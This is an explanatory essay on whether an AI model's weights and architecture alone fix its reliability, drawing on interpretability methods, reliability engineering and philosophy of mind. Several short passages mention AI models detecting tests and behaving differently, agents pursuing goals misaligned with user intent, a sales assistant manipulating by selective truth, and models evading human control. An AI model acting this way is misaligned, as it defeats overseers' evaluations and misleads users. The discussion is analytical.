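# Whether internal structure alone determines the reliability of an AI model's outputs

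## What is inside a model and how researchers examine it

The internal structure of an AI model is whatever lies between its input and its output. In the neural networks that now dominate the field, this is arithmetic on a very large store of numbers, and anyone who has the numbers can copy them exactly and watch each step of the calculation. This raises the question, which hardly comes up for human experts, of whether two models that are the same inside must be right equally often. If they must, a buyer could in principle learn how far to trust a model by inspecting it well enough. Otherwise, the buyer also needs to know about things outside the model, perhaps including how its developer trained it.

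Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' notes, and two suppliers each send it a file. A technician compares the files number by number and finds no difference, but the suppliers' paperwork differs. One supplier says it trained its model for months on medical text, with doctors correcting the answers. The other says it only blended two general-purpose models. Should the hospital trust one file more than the other, or trust either of them?

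In 2026, IplanRio, the IT company of the city of Rio de Janeiro, published a model called Rio-3.5-Open-397B. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) recounts that the company first presented the model as its own development, "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", meaning that it had trained an existing model, Qwen, further. A developer of another model, Nex, posting as 00INDEX on the code-sharing site GitHub, objected that Rio's numbers were simply a weighted average of the numbers in Nex and Qwen, roughly six parts Nex to four parts Qwen. The company then rewrote its description. On prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B* page, it describes the model as a merge of those two models, followed by training on the outputs of a stronger one, and says it had uploaded the bare merge by mistake. The page showed 190,694 downloads in a month. The new description did not change the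 numbers in the copies people had already downloaded.

According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a US federal rule from late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about how they built, validated and maintained each AI tool. The California Attorney General (2026) compares these disclosures to a nutrition label and says they include the nature of the training data and the process of external validation. In January 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) proposed dropping the requirement. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, presents the cuts as a way to reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. How much a hospital would lose without the disclosures depends partly on how far a model's internal structure alone determines its reliability.

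### Architecture, weights and activations

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", with a number called a weight on every connection. Each neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the result to the next layer. For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a total of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A common rule, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron passes on 0. If the second weight were 1, it would pass on 3.5.

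The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections before the model has learned any values. The weights are all the numbers that a trained model has learned. Rio has roughly 397 billion of them (the "397B" in its name), and *Rio-3.5-Open-397B GGUF Quants*, a page of compressed copies, lists one at about 308 gibibytes. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while processing one input, such as the 0 and the 3.5 above. When a doctor moves from one patient's notes to the next, the activations change while the weights stay the same.

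Almost all language models use an architecture called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens: in "The student chose the class because it was easy", it lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying these networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

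$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that arrive from the layer below and $h_\ell$ for the ones that leave. The plus signs mean that each component adds its result to a running total, known as the residual stream, so a researcher can separate one component's contribution from the others'.

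After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. For "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The software that runs the model picks either the most probable token or a random one, with probable tokens favoured, and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text, with its weights unchanged. A one-page summary of a patient's notes takes several hundred rounds. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce those steps in the same way.

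Training sets the network's weights. Developers show the network a piece of text, have it predict the next token, and measure the error with a formula called a loss function. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. In the first stage, pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Developers choose the training procedure but not the individual weights it produces, and nobody writes down what each weight is for.

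A model's training history is the data, objectives, random choices and order of steps that produced its weights. The weights file need not contain any record of this history, but an outsider can sometimes recover part of it. The Nex developer, for example, could compare Rio with two other models whose weights were public. A hospital would find it harder to confirm a claim about medical training data. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a developer carried out a given training run, though *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, describes them as still computationally demanding and difficult to use on large models.

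### Three meanings of "internal structure"

Whether internal structure determines reliability depends on which structure a person has in mind, and people use the phrase for at least three things.

Some people use "internal structure" to mean the architecture. Rio could be produced by merging Nex and Qwen only because their layers match, so that every number in one file corresponds to a number in the other. All three models therefore have the same structure in this sense. A fourth model with random numbers in place of the learned ones would have it too, but would produce gibberish, so models with the same architecture can differ enormously in reliability. The architecture does set some limits. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory yields proofs that transformers cannot solve certain problems unless someone modifies the architecture or changes how the model generates its answers.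 Because such limits apply to all transformers, they are of little help to a hospital choosing among them.

Others use "internal structure" to mean the complete weights and the architecture, which together determine the whole calculation from input to output probabilities. The hospital's two files must therefore give the same probabilities for the same notes, whatever their histories, apart from small differences that hardware and software can introduce. Internal structure in this sense comes closest to determining reliability alone, but it still falls short, because reliability is the probability of a correct output for a stated set-up and stated conditions of use, and the weights specify neither. Hospitals also rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds web access, content processing and a chat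 interface to several models. Two such systems with the same weights could give a doctor different answers.

The third meaning is a partial description, which is any account of a model's internals that leaves something out. In practice, researchers produce partial descriptions because nobody can take in 397 billion numbers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a claim that a certain MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris. The claim may be true and still omit other parts of the network that do the same job. Two models could fit the same description and differ in everything it omits, so how much we can infer from it about their reliability depends on what it leaves out.

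One set of weights can have several good partial descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption that every network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one of these levels as the real one. The paper argues that networks should be studied the same way, with the useful breakdown depending on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If this is right, a claim that two models "work the same way inside" is incomplete until someone specifies the level of description. Comparing all the weights avoids this problem but doesn't explain how the models work.

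### Tools for looking inside

Interpretability is the effort to describe a model's computations in terms people can understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal causes of a model's behaviour. Its tools differ in what they examine and in how strong a conclusion they support.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher feeds a model many true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell from those activations alone which statements were true. The classifier is usually very simple, often little more than a weighted sum, so that a good result reflects information in the activations rather than work done by the probe. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

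Features are the units in which many researchers now try to describe activations. The obvious unit would be the single neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions to put them in, and so spread each concept over many neurons and let the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, meaning fixed patterns across many neurons at once. A model might have a direction for the colour blue, say, along which its activations move whenever the text concerns something blue. On the simplest version of this picture, an activation vector $h$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by its strength $\alpha_i$ on the current input:

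$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

To find the directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary. The experimenter chooses the dictionary's size, and a different size can split one feature into several. Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" for both the pattern inside the model and the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Barez and colleagues use it for the pattern, and only when the pattern has some causal effect on what the model does.

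A circuit is a set of components that carry out one task together, along with the connections that pass information between them. One much-studied task is completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the circuit would consist of the attention heads (the separate units within an attention component) that lead the model to "Ann". Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on a collection of similar sentences. Others trace how features combine to produce the answer to a single query. The two approaches can produce quite different diagrams of the same model, and both are partial descriptions.

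Causal interventions test whether a component matters by changing it. The crudest is ablation, which switches a component off. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If it is the model's only dog detector, the model should get worse at recognising dogs without it. In activation patching, a more delicate method, a researcher might run a model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the activations at one layer. She then runs it on "The key to the cabinet", replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and lets the calculation continue. If the probability of "are" rises relative to "is", something at that layer carries the information that the subject is plural, and the model uses it. The result holds only for that layer and that pair of sentences. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which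 applies patching to computer code, repeats earlier researchers' warning that patching gives evidence of a causal contribution under a particular set-up but does not explain the model's whole algorithm.

### Inspecting and testing

Researchers can inspect a model by examining its weights and activations, or test it by giving it inputs and checking only the outputs. A hospital could test its summariser on 500 old cases and have doctors mark the results. Testing is quicker and cheaper than inspection, and it directly measures what the hospital cares about, the quality of the summaries. It also works on models that the hospital can reach only through a supplier's website. Inspection requires the weights, or at least access to the activations, and suppliers often allow neither.

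Räuker and colleagues observe that test sets usually miss part of the range of inputs a model will meet in use. A model may also have met the test questions during training, or may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. It can also reach the right answers by the wrong process. For example, one summariser might work out the diagnosis from the body of the notes while another copies it from the heading. If every note in the test has an accurate heading, the two get the same marks. In an old thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally machines of this kind, since the models produce text that is absent from their training data, but they regard success on a test as fallible evidence of the underlying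 ability.

These worries concern models that behave alike but differ inside. The hospital's two files are the same inside, so testing one also tests the other, as long as the same software runs both on the same cases. If the test is too narrow, that limits what it shows about both files.

Inspection is attractive mainly for questions that tests cannot settle. A test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but it cannot rule that ability out, and Barez and colleagues include verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that require mechanistic analysis. They also acknowledge that such analysis is slow and expensive, and that its explanations are often incomplete. Inspection still depends on testing, because researchers who ablate a neuron or patch an activation learn what it does by watching the output, and they must observe a behaviour before they can look for its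 cause. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the sharp contrast between the two approaches misleading at best.

Both kinds of evidence also go out of date. If the supplier trains the model further after the sale, the weights change, and the 500 marked cases describe a model the hospital no longer runs.

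## What reliability is a property of

Engineers were defining reliability long before language models existed, and their definitions mention conditions. The ISO/IEC specification TS 5723 (2022) defines it as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a stated time and in stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, quotes this definition and treats reliability as the overall correctness of an AI system's operation in the conditions its users expect. A car battery, for example, may last six years in a mild climate and three in a desert, so a buyer who asks how long it will last also needs to mention the climate.

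Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed. They count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system admits it can't answer and calls in a human. Someone who counts only wrong answers as failures would get a different reliability figure for the same system. The simplest way to compare two models is to ask only whether each output is correct.

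### Reliability as a probability

Software engineers call the mix of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits the idea to Musa's 1993 work and uses it to define the unreliability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A classifier's unreliability is the probability that it puts the next input in the wrong category when inputs arrive with the frequencies in the profile.

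A language model needs two more variables, because the software that runs it can affect its outputs and because correct answers change over time. Let $w$ stand for the weights together with the architecture, and $s$ for the execution stack, meaning the hardware, software and settings that turn weights and an input into an output. Let $D$ be the distribution of inputs and $t$ the time at which someone checks the output against the facts. Reliability is then

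$$R(w,s,D,t) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{running } w \text{ on } s \text{ with input } x \text{ gives an output correct at } t\big]$$

To estimate it, a tester draws an input at random from $D$, runs the model, marks the output, and repeats. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) interprets the corresponding error probability as the share of failures in an endless series of independent draws. Written out as a sum over inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, the formula separates what the model contributes from what its surroundings contribute:

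$$R(w,s,D,t) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y P_{w,s}(y \mid x)\, c_t(x,y)$$

$D(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs. The middle term, $P_{w,s}(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the model, on that stack, responds with $y$, and it is the only term that contains the weights. The last term, $c_t(x,y)$, is 1 if $y$ is a correct response to $x$ at time $t$ and 0 if it isn't.

The input $x$ is everything the model receives, which is usually much more than the user typed. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), any documents the software has retrieved, the conversation so far, and any stored memory from previous conversations. Two doctors at different hospitals who type the same question may therefore give identical models different inputs.

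Reliability depends on the time $t$ because correct answers can change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A model that always gave the capital as "Astana" would have been right, then wrong for three years, then right again, without any change to its weights.

$R$ is the probability that one output is correct, whereas the ISO definition concerns a period without failure. If a hospital's summariser is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes in a day of 20 summaries is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. But errors may well not be independent. If one ward's template causes errors, they will cluster in that ward's summaries.

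Suppose a model answers 95% of common questions correctly and 60% of rare ones. At a clinic where 90% of the questions are common, its reliability is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

or 91.5%. At a specialist centre where only 40% are common, it is $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 0.74$, or 74%. The two sites could be running copies of the same file on the same machines.

The mix of questions can also determine which of two models is better. A second model that is right on 90% of common questions and 80% of rare ones would score 89% at the clinic, slightly below the first model, but 84% at the specialist centre, well above it. The two models would tie if 80% of the questions were common.

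*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a real model with a gap of this size. In an evaluation called HIP-LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Weighting those scores nine to one would give a reliability of 87.3%, and weighting them four to six would give 69.5%. The evaluators also tried different weightings, but chose them for illustration and did not measure what real users ask. Measuring that would be hard because a full profile would have to cover users' languages, expertise, documents and conversation histories, and records of use often contain few examples of important groups of tasks.

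### Benchmark scores, calibration and trustworthiness

A benchmark score estimates $R$ for one set of conditions: the test's questions in the proportions its makers chose, the stack they ran, and their answer key. NIST therefore advises developers to pair any accuracy figure with a test set that represents expected use. The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested AI agents on simulated airline customer service. They dropped 24 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, and the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

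Some definitions tie reliability to past results. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for a panel of experts, defines it as a capacity that an AI has demonstrated by its previous performance at a task. Taken literally, this definition makes a model with a long record reliable, but not yet a copy of it made this morning. It seems better to treat the record as evidence of reliability. The record then counts equally for the copy, provided that the copy runs on the same stack and receives similar inputs.

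Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is less reliable than one that is right on 90% and always reports 99% confidence. Users of the first model will still have a better idea of when to check its answers.

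Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly. They divide it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, and measure these separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always fails therefore gets the top score of 1, as does one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found only small gains in reliability in this sense, although accuracy had risen substantially. These measures are useful for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, but they measure something different from $R$.

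Trustworthiness is broader still. NIST treats being valid and reliable as its foundation, and adds safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy and fairness. When we call a person trustworthy, we usually also mean that they are honest and have good intentions. A sales assistant might tell customers only true things, but choose which ones to tell so that they buy the more expensive product. If only correctness is scored, this assistant has an $R$ of 100%. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can score well on their own measures "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

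### The generality problem

Philosophers found that they needed to specify conditions when they tried to explain justified belief. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a process that reliably produces true beliefs produced it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that its defenders have not specified which process they mean.

In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events from the light on the leaves to the activity in her brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's process belongs to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable. Recognising maples by their distinctive look is much more reliable. Naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction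 is generally unreliable, and Smith's process is also of this type, because a window pane is solid. Reliabilism can't be applied to her belief until someone chooses among these types on principle.

Conee and Feldman consider types drawn from common sense, psychology and the context of the conversation, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". An overview of the debate on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no agreed solution.

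Lyons's solution, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, is to classify a process by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs, together with general factors that affect how it runs, such as attention or drunkenness in a human thinker. For example, a person can multiply 6 by 7 by looking up the answer in a table or by adding 6 seven times, which are different algorithms that give the same answer. This solution suits computers rather well because a neural network's weights and execution stack specify the whole procedure, whereas psychologists have to infer people's algorithms from experiments.

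This leaves open which inputs to count. Lyons sets aside the choice of environment as a separate problem, and notes that one algorithm can be highly reliable on one range of inputs and unreliable on another. Conee and Feldman likewise treat the choice of situations as a second task for reliabilists. For an AI model, this means choosing $D$.

Suppose the hospital's model has just summarised 40 pages of notes on a patient with a rare kidney disease. The model is right on 97% of all patients' notes, 93% of kidney patients' notes and 80% of notes longer than 30 pages. All three figures are correct and describe groups that include this summary, so which should the doctor use?

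Choosing the narrowest possible group doesn't help. If $D$ contains only this one set of notes, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, then $R$ is 1 if the summary is right and 0 if it is wrong. Finding $R$ then means finding out whether the summary is right, which was the doctor's original question.

Conee and Feldman make a related objection to very narrow types of process. Their character Jones identifies elms by counting the notches on a leaf, dividing by six, and checking whether he gets nine, which he believes is the elm's magic number. If only elms have leaves with exactly that many notches, Jones can't go wrong on this leaf. The narrow type then makes his numerology look as good as an expert's knowledge, although his method would lead to mistakes on a wider range of trees.

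The problem is less serious for a hospital than for a theory of justification, which must say which type matters for each belief. The hospital can choose whatever $D$ suits the decision it faces, though the model's weights don't determine which $D$ that is. To decide whether to buy the model, it needs a $D$ that resembles next year's patients. A doctor deciding whether to check one summary would do better with a narrower group of similar patients, but a narrower group has fewer past cases to measure.

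### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

Reliability is a tendency to get things right, and philosophers call such tendencies dispositions. A standard example is fragility, the disposition to break when struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) takes dispositions to be intrinsic, meaning they depend only on the thing itself and perhaps on the laws of nature. On his view, exact duplicates governed by the same laws have the same dispositions.

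To defend this view, Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass and would cast a protective spell the moment anyone struck it. The glass would not break if struck, whereas an identical glass from the same production line would. Lewis still calls both glasses fragile, because the protection comes from the sorcerer. By the same reasoning, if a hospital pharmacist corrects every summary before the doctors read it, the doctors see fewer errors, but the model is no more reliable than a copy used elsewhere. The hospital could correctly say that its whole system, including the pharmacist, is more reliable.

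Other dispositions seem to depend on an object's surroundings. If a homeowner changes the lock on the front door, the old key can no longer open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic in this way. Seungbae Park disputes her examples and lists Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar as philosophers who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. A philosopher who agrees with Lewis could reply that the key's real disposition is to turn locks of a certain shape, and that it keeps this disposition whatever happens to the door.

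A model can be described in the same two ways as the key. "This model is right 91.5% of the time at the clinic" is like "this key opens the front door", because it can stop being true when the clinic's patients change. "This model would be right 91.5% of the time on this fixed mix of questions, run on this stack and marked by this answer key" is like the claim about locks of a certain shape. If it is true of one copy of the model, it is true of every copy, wherever the copy is. Reliability is therefore extrinsic when the surroundings supply $D$, $s$ and $t$, and intrinsic when the claim specifies them, at least in Lewis's sense that duplicates must share it.

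The part of reliability that is intrinsic to a model is its full mapping from inputs to outputs, $P_{w,s}(y \mid x)$ for every possible $x$. If two models have the same mapping, they are equally reliable for every $D$ and every $t$, because the other terms in the sum are equal. The converse is false, because two models can make different mistakes equally often.

The weights determine this mapping only if we also specify how a machine carries out the arithmetic. The execution stack is roughly analogous to the laws of nature in Lewis's principle.

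The mapping is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs exactly 1,000 tokens long. A weights file is compact and can be used to compute any entry in the mapping, but someone still has to choose which entries to compute and check whether the answers are true.

### Whether safety is a property of models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that with few exceptions nobody can settle whether an AI is safe by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email might just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. An honest marketer could ask for much the same text. A model could avoid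 helping phishers only by refusing to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that "can't be used for bad things".

The argument works because two requests can be identical in everything the model receives and still differ in what the user will do with the output. Reliability can also depend on facts missing from the input. If a patient has stopped taking a drug and nobody has recorded it, no model can infer this from the notes. But in many cases the notes contain what a correct summary needs, and then the model's own processing determines whether the summary is correct.

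Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. They and Rabanser were also among the researchers who tested the 15 models. To compare them, the researchers gave each model the same tasks and surrounding software on each benchmark, but acknowledged that different software might have produced different results.

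In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. This is a practical point about where to put safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it, since they don't think work on models is useless. A more direct reply is that some models are worse than others in almost any conditions. A model that is right on 90% of common questions and 50% of rare ones is less reliable than the model that is right on 95% and 60%, whatever the mix of questions.

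The word "almost" is needed because even a terrible model can be reliable under an artificial $D$. A model that answers "no" to everything is perfectly reliable on questions whose answer is always no. Such cases show that reliability always involves some choice of conditions, but the questions a hospital asks don't all have the answer "no".

Safety researchers already make judgements meant to hold across many settings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts these with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models typically considers matters that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control. Such a judgement covers a range of conditions at once, and if it rests on the model's mapping from inputs to outputs,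 it applies equally to every identical copy on the same stack. The hospital could use it to decide which of two different models to avoid, but not to learn how often the other will be right about the hospital's own patients.

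## Identical weights with different training histories

The hospital's two files contain the same numbers, and only the suppliers' accounts of where the numbers came from differ. A more extreme pair of copies makes the effect of history easier to isolate. A developer produces one copy through months of training. The other is on a faulty disk that was filled with random bits and, by chance, ended up with exactly the same numbers. No text, training example or human decision influenced the numbers on the disk.

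Nobody will ever find such a disk, because if each of Rio's roughly 397 billion weights takes 16 bits, the chance that random bits would match them all is about one in $10^{1{,}900{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The case is still useful because the copies have identical weights but no shared history. Any difference that remains when people use them in the same way must therefore come from their histories.

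### The argument for equal reliability

The argument that the two copies are equally reliable has three premises:

1. The weights and the execution stack fix the probability of each output for each input.
2. The input and the facts fix which outputs are correct.
3. Both copies face the same inputs and the same facts.

It follows that once a set of weights exists, its training history has no separate influence on reliability. Training did make the first copy's weights what they are, and different training would almost certainly have produced different weights, and perhaps a worse model. Similarly, a key that a locksmith cut to fit a door and a scrap of brass that the sea happened to wear into the same shape will both open that door.

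If $h$ stands for training history, the premise about weights amounts to

$$\Pr(y \mid x, w, s, h) = \Pr(y \mid x, w, s)$$

Someone who already knows the weights, the stack and the input can't improve a prediction of the output by learning the history as well.

The copies also have the same faults. If the trained copy memorised the answers to exam questions in its training data, the disk's copy will give the same answers, even though it was never trained on those questions. Both copies' exam scores will overstate their performance on new questions by the same amount.

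To see where the argument might fail, we can write reliability with $h$ in every place where history could enter:

$$R_h = \sum_x D_h(x) \sum_y P_{w,s,m_h}(y \mid x)\, c_t(x,y,h)$$

Here $m_h$ is anything a copy has stored besides its weights, and $D_h$ is the mix of inputs that people give to copies with history $h$. The last term now allows the same output to be correct from one copy and incorrect from another. The argument works if we can delete $h$ from all three places.

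### Stored state and unequal use

Two models with identical weights can still have different tokenisers. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, and it usually comes in a separate file. Developers build it from a sample of text before training starts, so it is part of a model's history that isn't stored in the weights. If one copy of a model came with a tokeniser that swapped the numbers for "now" and "not", its summaries would contain serious errors even though every weight matched.

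Some networks also store averages of the activations they produced during training and use them to rescale later activations. The premise about weights still holds if we count these averages as weights and the tokeniser as part of the execution stack. Notes saved from earlier conversations already count as input, and they reflect how people have used a copy rather than its training.

In practice, identical copies often face different inputs, because a model's history affects who buys it. Suppose two suppliers sell the earlier model, which was right 91.5% of the time at the clinic but only 74% at the specialist centre. One advertises its copy's medical training and sells mainly to specialist centres. The other says it made its copy by blending two general-purpose models, and sells to ordinary clinics. A survey of users would find that the "medically trained" copies were wrong more often than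 the "blended" ones, and readers might wrongly conclude that medical training had made the model worse.

The gap would disappear if the surveyors gave both copies the same questions. History predicts reliability in this survey only because it influences which questions people ask. So this premise works best as a rule for fair comparisons, and anyone who compares copies by their records in use should check that both were asked the same questions.

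### Twin Earth and Alex Reed

A more philosophical objection challenges the premise that the input and the facts determine which outputs are correct. A statement is correct if what it means is true. If its meaning depends on the speaker's history, the same sentence could be true when one copy of the model produces it and false when the other does.

The best-known argument that meaning depends on more than a speaker's internal state is in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been in the same state of mind when they said "water", but Putnam held that they were talking about different liquids. Philosophers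 use the term content externalism for the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the person who uses it.

One complaint about the example is that the two men can't be exact duplicates, since a human body is mostly water. This problem doesn't arise for weights files, which are lists of numbers and can match exactly.

A developer could train a model on articles about a cellist called Alex Reed, who was born in Leeds. In another country, a second developer could train a model on articles about a different cellist called Alex Reed, who was born in Hull, though every article about him mistakenly says Leeds. If by coincidence the two collections matched word for word and the developers made all the same choices, the two models would end up with the same weights. Both could then produce the sentence "Alex Reed was born in Leeds." If the name refers to whoever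 the training articles were about, the sentence is true when the first model produces it and false when the second does. The disk's copy never had any articles, so its sentence may not be about anybody.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend this kind of externalism for AI. They imagine SmartCredit, a network that a bank uses to score loan applicants. It gives one applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. The bank can show Lucie all of the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but she can't learn from them why "550" is a judgement on her finances. With other training data, the same starting network could have become a tool for guessing people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever think that looking for the meaning inside the network is like examining the molecules of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

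Cappelen and Dever's own account adapts Saul Kripke's theory of names. For Kripke, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because somebody once gave him that name and each later speaker learned it from an earlier one. Cappelen and Dever propose that training plays the role of that original naming for a network. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and score the network on how well it matches the labels, which ties its outputs to the property of being high risk.

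Theories on which a network's states get their subject matter from its causal history leave several cases open. In one, somebody in Oslo trains a network on photographs of ducks and emails it to a computer in Austin. It is unclear whether the new copy's states are also about ducks, but the email at least connects that copy to the ducks. If a disk holds an identical copy with no such connection, then on these theories that copy's outputs are probably about nothing.

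Philosophers disagree about whether language models can inherit reference in this way. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words can refer to things because the writers of its training texts used them to do so. But Kripke required each speaker in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and a model may have no intentions. Koch replies that models are built to continue existing patterns of use, and that this can take the place of the intention. Pepp drops the requirement. The Alex Reed objection needs some account like these to be right, because otherwise neither copy's "Alex Reed" refers to anyone in its own right, and the supposed difference between the copies disappears.

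### Swampman and the functions of internal states

Other externalists start from what an internal state is for. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical double. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that the double means anything by the sounds it makes, and argued that it "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place" (quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds*). Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and concluded that it would have no beliefs, because its evolutionary history would be wrong.

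Her reason was a teleological theory of content, or teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem these theories address with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but occasionally a bee does too. If a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. A teleological theory can count the frog's response to the bee as a mistake, because frogs have this state today due to its role in catching flies. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, regards the ability to explain error as an advantage of these theories, but adds that they are controversial because they make the content of present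 thoughts depend on an organism's past.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that a theory based only on evolution will struggle with language models, which didn't evolve. They favour Nicholas Shea's less demanding version. Shea agrees that a new Swampman's states have no settled content. On his view, its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure, because learning and design, like evolution, can create functions.

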